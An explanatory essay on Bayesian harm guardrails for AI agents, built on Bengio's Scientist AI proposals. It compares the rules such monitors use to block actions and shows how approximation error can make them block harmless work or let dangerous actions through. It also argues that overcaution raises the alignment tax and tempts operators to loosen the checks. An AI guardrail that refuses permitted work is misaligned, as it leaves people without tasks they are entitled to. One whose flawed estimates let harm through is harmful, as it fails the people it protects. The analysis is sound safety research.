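# The usefulness cost of overcautious AI guardrails built on inflated uncertainty

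## How a guardrail turns uncertainty about the world into blocked actions

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that estimates the risk of each action or answer an AI system proposes and blocks those whose risk is too high. Some researchers want to build guardrails that explicitly account for uncertainty. Such a guardrail would weight many rival theories of how the world works by their prior plausibility and fit to the data, then use them to calculate how likely an action is to cause harm. It can fail by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. Researchers disagree about how much blocking harmless actions matters and whether it makes the system any safer.

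Suppose an AI agent runs the pumps of a town's waterworks and proposes a routine flush of a pipe. According to one theory, flushing has a 30% chance of cutting off the water pressure at the hospital. The logs record 40 earlier flushes with no loss of pressure, which would have a probability of about six in ten million if the theory were true. But the neural network that weighs the theories is imperfect and gives this one a weight of 20%. The guardrail multiplies 20% by 30%, gets a 6% chance of harm, and blocks the flush because the limit is 5%. Bengio describes this kind of failure in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, where a guardrail rejects an action because its model treats an implausible hypothesis as plausible.

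### Theories, posteriors and two rules for blocking

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest mathematical account of such a guardrail. A theory, written τ, is a complete hypothesis about how the world works. It assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every action in every context. Harm, written H = 1, either happens or doesn't, and the paper doesn't specify what counts as harm.

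Each theory starts with a prior, P(τ), which is its plausibility before any data come in. Bengio suggests a prior that favours short theories, so that every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. The posterior is the probability that the theory deserves once the data D are in, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

The factor P(D | τ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if τ were true. The sum in the denominator runs over all theories and makes the posteriors add up to one. If the only two theories at the waterworks are that flushing is harmless and that it carries the 30% risk, and they have equal priors, then after 40 uneventful flushes the posterior of the second theory is about six in ten million. For its 20% to be correct, its prior would have to be nearly 400,000 times that of the first.

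A guardrail still needs a rule that turns many theories into one decision. Bengio and colleagues picture a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The committee could vote on whether an action is dangerous, but the member who is right might be in the minority. Or it could use the highest estimate of harm from any member, which the true risk can never exceed because one of the members is right.

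Voting, with each theory's vote weighted by its posterior, gives the averaging rule. Writing x for the context and the proposed action, the guardrail blocks if

Σ P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) > C

where C is the harm threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which the guardrail blocks. The waterworks guardrail used this rule with C = 5%.

Deferring to the pessimist gives the cautious-theory rule. The guardrail blocks if any theory that counts as plausible gives the action a harm probability above C:

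max P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) > C, with τ ranging over the plausible theories only

The plausibility cutoff, α, determines which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. With four theories weighing 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a cutoff of 0.1 keeps the top three, and a cutoff of 0.04 keeps all four. A lower α therefore means more theories, and more chances that one of them will lead the guardrail to block an action.

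The attraction of the second rule is a guarantee. Suppose that the true theory has prior P(τ*), and that α is smaller than δ · P(τ*) for some small δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at every moment, and the highest harm probability on the list is at least as high as the true one. The price shows up as soon as one puts in numbers. For 95% confidence and a true theory whose prior was one in a thousand, α must lie below 0.00005, which can let in a great many theories of very little weight. (In the paper's own toy experiment, with simulated slot machines, low cutoffs made the guardrail reject almost everything.)

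### Why the posterior has to be approximated

Both rules assume the posterior is already known. That is reasonable in the slot-machine experiment, where the unknown is a string of ten yes-or-no values and a computer can go through all 1,024 possible strings. With 300 values there would be about 2 × 10^90 strings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the denominator of Bayes' rule has a term for each. Bengio wants the theories to be computer programs of any length, so the list would be infinite.

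Statisticians have long been able to sample from a posterior without computing that denominator. The best-known method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, samples theories in proportion to their posterior weight, but it is slow and must start over for each new set of observations. Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, point out that a scientific project with 10,000 observations to interpret would need 10,000 separate runs. That is too slow for a guardrail that must run before every action.

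The favoured alternative is amortised inference. Engineers use a lot of computation once to train a neural network that approximates the posterior, and each query is then fast. Bengio likes that a larger network and longer training can keep improving the approximation even without new data. But the network will always be somewhat wrong. Bengio and colleagues include the effect of that error among their open problems, and add that the list of plausible theories is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

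### Two divergences and two kinds of error

To train an approximation q towards the exact posterior p, one needs a measure of the gap between them. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Because one can average over either distribution, it comes in two versions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) · log [p(τ) / q(τ)]

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) · log [q(τ) / p(τ)]

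Bengio and colleagues show that when observations are independent, each one adds on average KL(truth‖rival) to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory over the rival. If flushing is harmless, each quiet flush adds about 0.36, so 40 of them make odds of roughly 1.6 million to one.

Both versions equal zero when q matches p exactly, so minimising either one would give the same result if the approximation were flexible enough and training were perfect. The choice matters when q comes from a family of distributions too simple to match p.

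Each term in KL(p‖q) is weighted by p(τ), the probability that p gives to theory τ. If p gives a theory real weight and q gives it almost none, the ratio p/q becomes enormous and so does the divergence, so q has to put some probability on every theory that p supports. If p gives a theory almost no weight, its term nearly vanishes, however much weight q gives it. Overweighting a bad theory raises the divergence only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and q has less left for the good theories. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion by splitting the formula in two. The first part, the average of log p, does not depend on q, and the second rewards q for being above zero wherever p is, which leads to mass covering.

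KL(q‖p) weights each theory by q(τ) instead, which reverses the penalties. Putting weight on a theory that p rules out is now heavily penalised, but dropping a theory adds no direct penalty, because a term with q(τ) = 0 is zero whatever p is. When p has several peaks, or modes, the minimising q therefore tends to concentrate on one and leave out the others.

An approximation makes a mass-covering error when it spreads probability too widely. Theories that gain plausibility this way, though the exact posterior gives them almost none, are spurious theories. An approximation makes a mode-seeking error when it settles on a few theories and drops other plausible ones. Bengio considers these dropped theories, called missing theories, far more dangerous than spurious ones.

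A guardrail that uses standard approximate inference is more likely to miss theories than to invent them, so approximate inference is not inherently cautious. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) explains that KL(q‖p) is convenient when one can evaluate the prior and the likelihood but cannot easily sample from the posterior, and KL(p‖q) when one can sample. The first situation is very common, so standard methods minimise KL(q‖p). *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (Jiang, Matsubara and Tran, 2026) describes picking a single peak and understating the posterior's spread as a well-documented defect of these methods.

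Uncertainty becomes inflated when somebody corrects for posteriors that are too narrow. Patel and colleagues review methods that change the training objective to widen posteriors deliberately, on the grounds that scientists can tolerate too much spread better than too little. They count the resulting overly conservative posteriors as a shortcoming. A safety engineer who fears that some theories are missing has the same reason to make this correction, but in her case the excess spread leads to blocked actions.

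### A posterior with two peaks

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each theory is a point on a line, and the exact posterior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1, centred on −3 and 3. The data then support two clusters of theories and give very little support to anything between them.

Now approximate this posterior with a single normal distribution. Bach and colleagues give the general result that the best normal under KL(p‖q) has the same mean and the same variance as the target. The mean here is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the width of each peak and 9 from the distance of the peaks from the centre. Under KL(q‖p) the best normal sits almost exactly on one of the peaks. Scoring both candidates with both formulas, in natural logarithms, makes the preference plain:

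| Approximation | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Normal with mean 3, variance 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The broad normal approximation is highest at 0, between the exact posterior's peaks. The region from −1 to 1 holds about 2.3% of the exact posterior and about 25% of the approximation. Suppose that theories in that region give some action a 0.3 chance of harm and all other theories give it none. The average harm probability is then about 0.7% under the exact posterior (0.3 × 2.3%) and about 7.4% under the approximation. A guardrail with a 5% harm threshold should allow the action, but it blocks the action because it uses the approximation.

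The cautious-theory rule performs worse. We can divide the line into blocks two units wide, with the middle block running from −1 to 1, and treat each block as one theory. Under the exact posterior, the middle block is less likely than the four blocks that make up the peaks, and the rule includes it only if α is about 0.023 or less. Under the broad normal, the middle block is the most likely theory, so the rule includes it at every value of α, and adjusting the cutoff cannot unblock the action.

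The same picture also shows why anyone would accept such an approximation. If the theories below −1 are instead the ones that give a 0.3 chance of harm, the exact average is about 15% and the action should be blocked. The broad normal gives 11%, so the guardrail blocks the action. The narrow normal on the peak at 3 gives about 0.001%, so the guardrail allows it.

The tenfold inflation shows that an approximation can be the best available by a reasonable criterion and still assign its highest probability where the data give almost no support. It does not estimate the inflation in a working guardrail, because real posteriors over theories have far more than one dimension and a neural network is far more flexible than a single normal curve.

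### Where overcaution comes from

A guardrail is overcautious when it blocks actions that the exact posterior and the operator's stated risk tolerance would allow. At least three faults can cause this, and they need different repairs even though they all look the same from outside.

Posterior error is the fault in both the waterworks case and the case of the valley between the peaks. The rule and the threshold are sound, but the posterior weights are wrong. The fix is a better approximation of the posterior, through more computing power or better training.

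Caution by design comes from the cautious-theory rule and would remain even if the weights were perfect. In the two-peak case, with the exact posterior and α at 0.01, the rule still includes the middle block and blocks the action, although the averaged risk is only 0.7%. This is intended, because the rule is designed to let a minority theory block an action. More data may make such a theory implausible, but Bengio and colleagues concede that some simple theories could stay consistent with a dataset of any size and keep classifying harmless actions as harmful. They leave open how to bound the resulting loss.

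The operator can also set the harm threshold C too low for her own purposes, which she can fix just by raising it. If she accepts a 5% risk of harm but sets C at 0.5%, the guardrail will block an action with a 0.7% risk, even if it uses the averaging rule with the exact posterior.

Changing C is the easiest remedy, whatever the fault. Operators can also loosen a guardrail, meaning let more actions through, by granting exemptions or switching it off. Raising C is a blunt remedy for posterior error. An increase from 5% to 8% allows the harmless action in the two-peak example, whose estimated risk was 7.4%, but also any action whose 7% risk is real. Telling the faults apart would require the exact posterior, which nobody has outside toy problems. The dispute over overcaution in this kind of guardrail is chiefly about posterior error, and the other two sources matter mostly because they are easily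 mistaken for it.

No company's record can settle that dispute directly, because the filters AI companies run today are trained classifiers, which work differently. Developers collect examples of harmful and harmless text, fit a model that scores new text, and block whatever scores above a cut-off. The model has no explicit list of theories and no posterior over them. Bengio observes that ordinary training is likely to settle implicitly on one explanation of the data and ignore other plausible ones. When a classifier refuses a chemistry student's homework question, the likely causes are mislabelled examples, vocabulary that the question shares with dangerous requests, or a strict cut-off. Guardrails that weigh theories are for now confined to research programmes such as Bengio's Scientist AI, which Wiblin still calls a proposal in his introduction to an interview with Bengio on the 80,000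 Hours podcast. Deployed filters therefore provide good evidence about the harm false blocks do and how operators respond to them, but only indirect evidence about how often a posterior-based guardrail would produce them.

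## The view that extra false theories are the safer error

A developer who cannot get the exact posterior can still influence which way the approximation errs. In February 2024, Bengio argued that including spurious theories is a much safer error than missing true ones, because spurious theories make a guardrail block too much, while missing theories make it block too little. If he is right, deliberately widening the posterior is a sensible precaution, even though the guardrail will then block some harmless actions.

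### Three errors of unequal danger

A network that approximates the posterior can miss a plausible theory, include an incorrect one, or have the right theories with slightly wrong probabilities. Bengio treats the last error as a matter of tuning, because more training reduces it and the training error shows roughly how large it is. Developers can therefore put a confidence interval around the estimated risk. He regards missing theories as the serious danger, since they can leave the system confident and wrong about harm. If the only error is including incorrect theories, he writes, that "would not be too worrisome in our context". The guardrail would block some harmless actions, but its risk estimate would still take the correct theory into account.

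The word "only" limits the claim to a network that has added false theories without dropping any real ones. The "context" is a guardrail that follows the cautious-theory rule, which blocks an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm.

A year later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the long research plan for Scientist AI, named only two problems for a network with limited training. The network could miss a peak of the posterior, or it could misjudge the shape of a peak it had found. The plan no longer listed spurious theories as a problem. For misjudged shapes, it recommended a stricter threshold, which again meant blocking more.

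### Why a longer list cannot hide a danger

The core of the argument is a short proof. Let S be the list of theories that the guardrail consults, and let S′ be the same list with some spurious theories added. Whichever theory on S gives the highest harm estimate is also on S′. If the true theory τ* is on S, then

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over S ≤ max over S′

where both maxima are of the harm probability P(H = 1 | x, τ, D). When the guardrail with the longer list lets an action through, the maximum over S′ is at most C, so the true risk is at most C as well.

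Suppose the waterworks guardrail uses two theories to estimate the chance that the flush will cut off the hospital, and blocks the flush if the highest estimate is above 5%. One theory puts the chance at zero. The other, which is true, puts it at 8% because of a worn valve, so the guardrail blocks the flush. Adding a false theory with a 30% estimate raises the maximum to 30%, and the flush stays blocked. Adding a hundred false theories with estimates of zero changes nothing, because the maximum is still 8%. But if the network loses the worn-valve theory, the maximum drops to zero and the flush goes ahead.

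The proof works for any number of spurious theories, however absurd, but it requires S′ to contain everything on S.

### Spurious theories are easier to find

Bengio's second reason is that developers can find spurious theories by drawing theories from the network and checking each one against the data. They can then train the network to give less weight to those that fail. In the original waterworks example, where the spurious theory had a weight of 20%, ten draws would have an 89% chance of including it at least once, and the 40 quiet flushes would then count against it. A plausible theory with an estimated weight of one in a million would take about a million draws to appear, and until then developers couldn't tell from the draws that it exists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares finding such theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's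 mountains with only an altimeter.

Recent work on GFlowNets, a family of neural samplers that the Scientist AI plan would use to sample theories, supports him on missing theories. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which a sampler finds the peaks that are easy to reach, gathers most of its further training data there, and gets only weak corrections from the peaks it seldom visits. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) compared four training losses on a grid with a peak in each corner and low-reward regions in between. The two most mass-covering losses, one of them KL(p‖q), found more peaks, and found them sooner, than the standard loss, which corresponds to KL(q‖p). The most mode-seeking loss got stuck at the first peak it reached. These results are a good reason to prefer mass-covering training if missing theories are the worry. However, counting peaks doesn't measure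 how much weight a loss leaves on the low-reward regions between them, where the spurious theories would be.

Bengio would also draw theories from a second, more exploratory generator, and would have the network consider every theory in the scientific literature. The network could then miss only theories that humans had also missed.

Sampling is a weaker check on spurious theories than the 20% example suggests. It finds a theory quickly only if the theory has a large weight, whereas the cautious-theory rule lets any theory above the cutoff block an action. With α at 0.00005, a spurious theory with a weight of one in ten thousand can stop the flush, and it takes about 10,000 draws to turn up. (Drawing only from theories that predict harm, which Bengio also proposes, should find it sooner.)

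### What a false block costs

False blocks still cost something, so the view needs an argument that they cost less than accidents. Let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if harm occurs, and V the value of acting. Blocking is right when the expected loss exceeds the value:

p · L > V, or equivalently p > V / L

Suppose the flush saves €2,000 in later repairs, and a loss of pressure at the hospital would cost €10 million. Blocking the flush is then right whenever the probability of that loss is above one in 5,000, or 0.02%. Just above that level, about 4,999 of every 5,000 blocked flushes would have done no harm. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why evolution has left bodies with so much needless pain, vomiting and anxiety. When a response does little harm, a missed danger would do great harm and it is uncertain whether the danger is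 present, the best system gives frequent false alarms.

With the same figures, a tenfold overestimate of risk and a tenfold underestimate can differ in cost. If the exact posterior risk is 0.01% and the guardrail estimates 0.1%, it blocks a flush with an expected net value of €1,000. If the exact risk is 0.1% and the guardrail estimates 0.01%, it allows a flush with an expected net loss of €8,000. A false block can never cost more than €2,000 here, while a wrongly allowed flush can cost nearly €10 million.

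This argument supports a low harm threshold better than it supports an inflated estimate. The threshold should equal V / L, so it already accounts for the size of the loss. An operator who sets C at 0.02% and also inflates p counts the loss twice. Some inflation makes sense if she knows that p may be wrong by a factor of ten but cannot tell in which direction, because the €8,000 mistake then outweighs the €1,000 false block unless false blocks are more than eight times as common. But Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, so the principle gives no reason to keep an avoidable error in the posterior.

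The calculation also assumes that refusing to act is harmless. If the pipe holds contaminated water, leaving it unflushed is also risky, and the comparison has to include both risks.

### A definition of caution that ignores hedging

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since formally defined the preference for one kind of error as a property they call epistemic caution. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sets out the theory of a predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements, including the statement that some action will cause harm. Most of them, including Bengio, are at LawZero, a research organisation.

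Let P be the exact posterior probability of a statement, Q the predictor's estimate of it, and ρ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the tolerance. The predictor fails on a query if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails on a query if it estimates the chance of harm at below 5% when the exact posterior probability is above 10%. Training yields epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which the predictor fails tends to zero as training continues.

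A predictor therefore fails only when it is more confident, in either direction, than the posterior justifies, so excess hedging never counts as a failure. A predictor that answers 50% to every question has no failures at any value of ρ, yet a guardrail that relied on it would block every action if C were below 50%. Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define an accurate predictor more strictly, as one that is epistemically cautious and also approaches the posterior.

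They then give a short proof that their predictor will have this property. A failure requires a gap between Q and P of more than ρ/2. They assume that, as training continues, the share of queries with a gap larger than some δ tends to zero, and that δ also tends to zero. Once δ is below ρ/2, every failure is among those queries, so the share of queries that fail also tends to zero.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption. If the predictor converges to the posterior, large overestimates become as rare as large underestimates, and the proof gives no reason to expect a half-trained predictor to err on the side of hedging. The paper concedes that the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training, and suggests using wide confidence intervals where safety is critical.

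### How averaging can hide a danger

The proof about the longer list does not apply to the averaging rule, because probabilities sum to one and any weight that spurious theories gain comes from the others. Let p now be the average harm probability under the exact posterior. Suppose spurious theories take a share s of the total weight, drawn evenly from all the other theories, and give the action an average harm probability of h. The guardrail's estimate becomes

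(1 − s) · p + s · h

which always lies between p and h. If h is above the harm threshold, the spurious theories may block a harmless action but cannot release one that the guardrail should block. If h is below the threshold the reverse is true: they cannot cause a false block, but they can let a dangerous action through.

Suppose now that, in the two-peak example from the previous section, theories within a distance of 1 from either peak give the action a 0.3 chance of harm, and all others give it none. The exact posterior puts about 68% of its weight on the theories that predict harm, so the average harm probability is about 20%. The broad normal curve puts only about 32% of its weight there, because much of it has moved into the valley and the tails, and so gives an average of about 10%. A guardrail with a 15% threshold should block the action, but it allows the action if it uses the broad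 curve.

The narrow normal curve on one peak gets this case right because the half of the plausible theories it kept gives the same 20% as the half it dropped. The mode-seeking error is therefore harmless here, while the mass-covering error hides the danger. Under the definition of epistemic caution with ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 10% is not confident enough to count as a failure, so the definition would not catch the problem.

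Satellite operators know a version of this problem as probability dilution. They estimate the chance that two satellites will collide by averaging over the paths each might be on. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) points out that satellites are metres across, while the uncertainty about their paths is usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres for forecasts more than a week ahead. Suppose two satellites have a combined radius of 10 metres and their best-estimated paths meet exactly. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 metres in each direction across the path, the computed probability of collision is about 0.12%. With a standard deviation of one kilometre, it is about 0.005%. An operator who relies on that number will always conclude that the satellites are safe, whether or not they are. The uncertainty here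 comes from poor tracking rather than a faulty approximation, but the arithmetic is the same, because harm occupies a small region and spreading probability more widely leaves less of it there.

This matters because later versions of Bengio's proposal use averages, and the February 2024 reassurance that the correct theory is still on the list is much weaker when the guardrail averages over that list. The risk estimate in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* averages over all plausible explanations, although the plan would also raise a warning if harm were plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe in 2026 can average over a sample of explanatory statements. They recommend a safety margin for approximation error, and a margin of about six percentage points would have been enough to block the action in the two-peak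 case.

### How the true theory can fall off the list

Under the cautious-theory rule, spurious theories can also do damage by affecting which other theories are included on the list, because the plausibility cutoff is relative to the weight of higher-ranked theories.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.05. Under the exact posterior, a theory that predicts no harm has a weight of 0.90, and the true theory, which predicts harm, has 0.10. The true theory needs at least 0.05 to be listed, so the guardrail includes it and blocks the action. Now suppose the approximation gives the leading theory 0.50, two spurious theories 0.24 each, and the true theory 0.02. The true theory still needs 0.05, so it drops off the list, even though the list has grown from two theories to three. If those three all predict no harm, the guardrail allows the action. The earlier proof fails here because S′ no longer contains S.

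Bengio's original post has a related weakness. When he writes his rule in symbols, he looks for a theory whose weight multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts (its joint probability with harm) exceeds a threshold. If the true theory predicts harm with a probability of 0.5, this product is 0.05 when the theory's weight is 0.10, but only 0.01 when its weight is 0.02.

A high cutoff can exclude the true theory even when the posterior is exact. In a simulated slot-machine experiment, Bengio and colleagues found that, for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the highest estimate on the list was usually too low when α was high.

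Lowering the cutoff restores the guarantee if one knows how far to lower it. Suppose the approximation always leaves the true theory with at least a fraction k of its exact weight. The true theory then stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ as long as α is below k · δ · P(τ*). In the example, k is 0.2, so lowering the cutoff fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.01, brings the true theory back. The cutoff of 0.00005 from the previous section would have to fall to 0.00001, which would block still more actions. But nobody can measure k without the exact posterior. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio's summary of the slot-machine paper, lists how to correct conservatively for the predictor's errors as an open question. A co-author who reposted it on the AI Alignment Forum agreed that the hard part is obtaining a reliable posterior.

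Bengio's asymmetry therefore holds if the guardrail acts on the highest estimate and the cutoff is low enough to keep the true theory after other theories reduce its weight. It also holds under either rule if the spurious theories give high enough estimates for the action. The cautious-theory rule blocks an action if any consulted theory's estimate is above C, and the averaging rule blocks it if the average estimate is above C.

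Mass-covering training does not select for pessimism, because KL(p‖q) has no term for harm. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) argued that approximating a posterior without regard to the decision it will inform can lead to worse decisions, and proposed fitting the approximation to the losses involved in that decision. For a guardrail, that could mean taking the most care not to miss theories that predict harm. Any false theories admitted as a result would tend to be pessimistic ones, which pose little threat to safety but are the most likely to block harmless work.

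## The view that an overcautious guardrail can end up less safe

Bengio's case for tolerating spurious theories depends on the guardrail staying on with the settings its designers chose. But its operators can change those settings, and a guardrail that keeps blocking harmless work gives them a reason to. If their changes let dangerous actions through, the extra caution may leave the system less safe than a more accurate guardrail would have.

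Suppose the waterworks guardrail blocks most routine flushes and sediment is building up in the pipes. The manager can raise the harm threshold, which lets through more actions of every kind. She can exempt flushing from the check, which allows the harmless flushes but also the one with the worn valve, which has an 8% risk of cutting off the hospital. She can switch the guardrail off, as Uber did with the factory-fitted emergency braking on the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Or she can replace the system with a rival's agent that has no guardrail.

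### The alignment tax

Researchers call what a developer gives up for safety the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, defines the tax as whatever developers lose by making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one, including time, computing power, money and performance. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system.

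A guardrail like Bengio's needs extra computing power because a second model has to check the first. In 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio on making AI honest and safe*, Wiblin estimates that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would double the computing bill. Bengio calls that roughly right, though he expects a guardrail specialised in predicting harm to need less. The guardrail also reduces performance, because each false block leaves a task undone. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls this loss a performance tax. Inflated uncertainty increases this tax but not the computing bill.

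Several writers argue that a high alignment tax keeps safety methods from being used. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* holds that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a large one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) warns that any tax may slow the adoption of safer methods, because developers are under pressure to deploy their most capable model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) holds that a safety approach must be competitive to reduce existential risk, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) assesses each proposal's competitiveness alongside its safety. These writers all want to avoid the outcome Kokotajlo describes in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), in which unaligned AI systems outcompete aligned ones. They argue from incentives and do not count how often developers have dropped a safety method because of its tax.

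*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses an economic model to study the incentives of competing developers. When safety reduces performance only slightly, developers stay safe even if their capabilities are close. When it reduces performance a lot, subsidies that bring their capabilities closer together lead them to skimp on safety. An overcautious guardrail increases the performance lost to safety, and so pushes a market towards developers skimping on it.

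The tax varies widely between methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that rewarding each correct step of reasoning in mathematics gave better results than rewarding only the final answer. The paper also considers this method safer, which makes the tax negative. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic training data to make models better aligned, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

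Not every alignment tax drives developers away. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that every small tax would put developers at a disadvantage only in an efficient market, and that the near-term market for advanced AI is likely to be very inefficient. It adds that some restrictions remove almost nothing customers want, since nobody today would pay for an AI that plans billions of years ahead. A guardrail that blocked only such plans would face little commercial pressure, but one that blocked pipe flushes would face more because the waterworks needs them.

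### Unhelpfulness as a safety cost

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. It states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" from the company's perspective, and that Anthropic considers the risks of too much caution as real as the risks of doing harm. Most of the reasons it gives concern people who go without useful help, but two concern safety. The first is that needless refusals weaken the case that safety and helpfulness are compatible. The second is that commercial success pays for Anthropic's research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms, so it would lose some of that influence if few people wanted to use its model.

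Anthropic sells access to Claude, so this conclusion suits its business. The document also does not claim that overcaution leads anyone to loosen a guardrail. It accepts false blocks where the stakes are highest. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse real help towards a biological weapon even if the person asking is probably doing vaccine research. The same reasoning justified a very low harm threshold for the hospital's water.

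Bengio agrees with much of this account of companies. He told 80,000 Hours that competition makes them take risks they would otherwise avoid, and that they do not know how to stay competitive while giving strong guarantees of safety. He expects that most would use a technique that offered both, though he agreed with Wiblin that this would depend on the cost. He also explained that a predictor that is uncertain how to interpret a harm will give less extreme probabilities, so the guardrail will probably reject the request. He welcomes this as a safety feature, but each needless rejection makes the guardrail less useful to companies and so makes them less likely to adopt it.

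### Inflation that a higher threshold can undo

Whether loosening makes a guardrail less safe depends on how the inflation has changed its estimates. In the simplest case, inflation multiplies every estimate by the same factor. Let p be an action's harm probability under the exact posterior, and suppose the guardrail always estimates k · p, with k greater than 1. If the operator raises the harm threshold from C to k · C, the guardrail blocks an action when

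k · p > k · C, which is the same as p > C

With tenfold inflation and an intended threshold of 5%, she would set the threshold at 50%. An action with a real risk of 4% would get an estimate of 40% and pass, and one with a real risk of 6% would get 60% and stay blocked. Loosening the threshold loses nothing in this case, because every decision matches the one the exact posterior would have given.

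Because no probability can exceed 100%, the repair works only if k · C is below 100%. With tenfold inflation and an intended threshold of 20%, the guardrail would assign an estimate of 100% to every action with a real risk of 10% or more, so no threshold could allow a 12% risk and block a 25% risk.

A higher threshold can undo any other inflation that keeps actions in the same order of risk. Under the averaging rule, the estimate is (1 − s) · p + s · h, where s is the spurious theories' share of the weight and h is their average estimate. If h is the same for every action, the order does not change. With s at 20% and h at 30%, the estimate is 0.8 · p plus six percentage points, so raising the threshold from 5% to 10% restores the intended decisions exactly.

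### Inflation that changes the order

Spurious theories are more likely to be pessimistic about some actions than others. Take a safer action A and a riskier action B. The guardrail gives A the higher estimate if

h(A) − h(B) > [(1 − s) / s] · [p(B) − p(A)]

When s is 20%, the factor (1 − s) / s is 4. The order flips if A is more dangerous than B under the spurious theories by more than four times the margin by which B is really more dangerous than A.

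At the waterworks, a spurious theory with a weight of 20% raised the estimated risk of the harmless flush to 6%. Suppose the agent also proposes opening an old valve, which has a real risk of 7%. The spurious theory is about flushing and predicts no harm from the valve, so the estimated risk of opening it is 80% of 7%, or 5.6%. A threshold of 5% blocks both actions, and no threshold allows the flush while blocking the valve opening. If the manager raises the threshold in small steps, the guardrail allows the dangerous valve opening at 5.6%, before it allows the harmless flush at 6%.

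Under the cautious-theory rule the number of spurious theories matters more than their combined weight, because a single theory above the plausibility cutoff can set the estimate. Suppose the list contains n spurious theories, and that each gives every action an unrelated estimate, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. The highest estimate is then on average n / (n + 1), which is 91% for ten theories and 99% for ninety-nine. Now compare a harmless action with one whose true harm probability is 50%. The chance that the guardrail gives the harmful action the higher estimate is

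½ · (1 + 1/4ⁿ)

Without spurious theories, this is 100%. With two it falls to 53%, and with five to 50.05%, so the guardrail does barely better than chance.

In practice, spurious theories would be less erratic, and many would predict no harm from most actions. Together, they could still predict harm from a large share of harmless actions. If each theory independently predicts serious harm from only 1% of harmless actions, then at least one of 100 theories would predict serious harm from 63% of them. With 300 theories, the share would be 95%.

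The slot-machine experiment gives some support to the worry that raising the harm threshold may not help. At low plausibility cutoffs, the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested blocked nearly all actions, even at the larger harm thresholds they tried. Their guardrail used the exact posterior, so the pessimistic theories on its list were unlikely rather than spurious, but the operator would face the same difficulty.

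She could raise the plausibility cutoff instead, but that weakens the guarantee. Raising it tenfold from the earlier 0.00005 lowers the guaranteed probability that the true theory stays on the list from 95% to 50%.

### A break-even chance of loosening

An invented example shows when these effects outweigh the benefit of a strict guardrail. An agent proposes 90 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. A strict guardrail with inflated estimates lets no harmful actions through but blocks more than half of the harmless ones. A well-calibrated guardrail, whose estimates match the exact posterior, lets one harmful action through. If the operator loosens the strict guardrail until it is as useful as the well-calibrated one, it lets four through, because spurious theories make it rate some harmless actions as riskier than harmful ones.

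| Guardrail | Harmless actions allowed, out of 90 | Harmful actions missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 0 |
| Well calibrated | 80 | 1 |
| Strict, after loosening | 80 | 4 |

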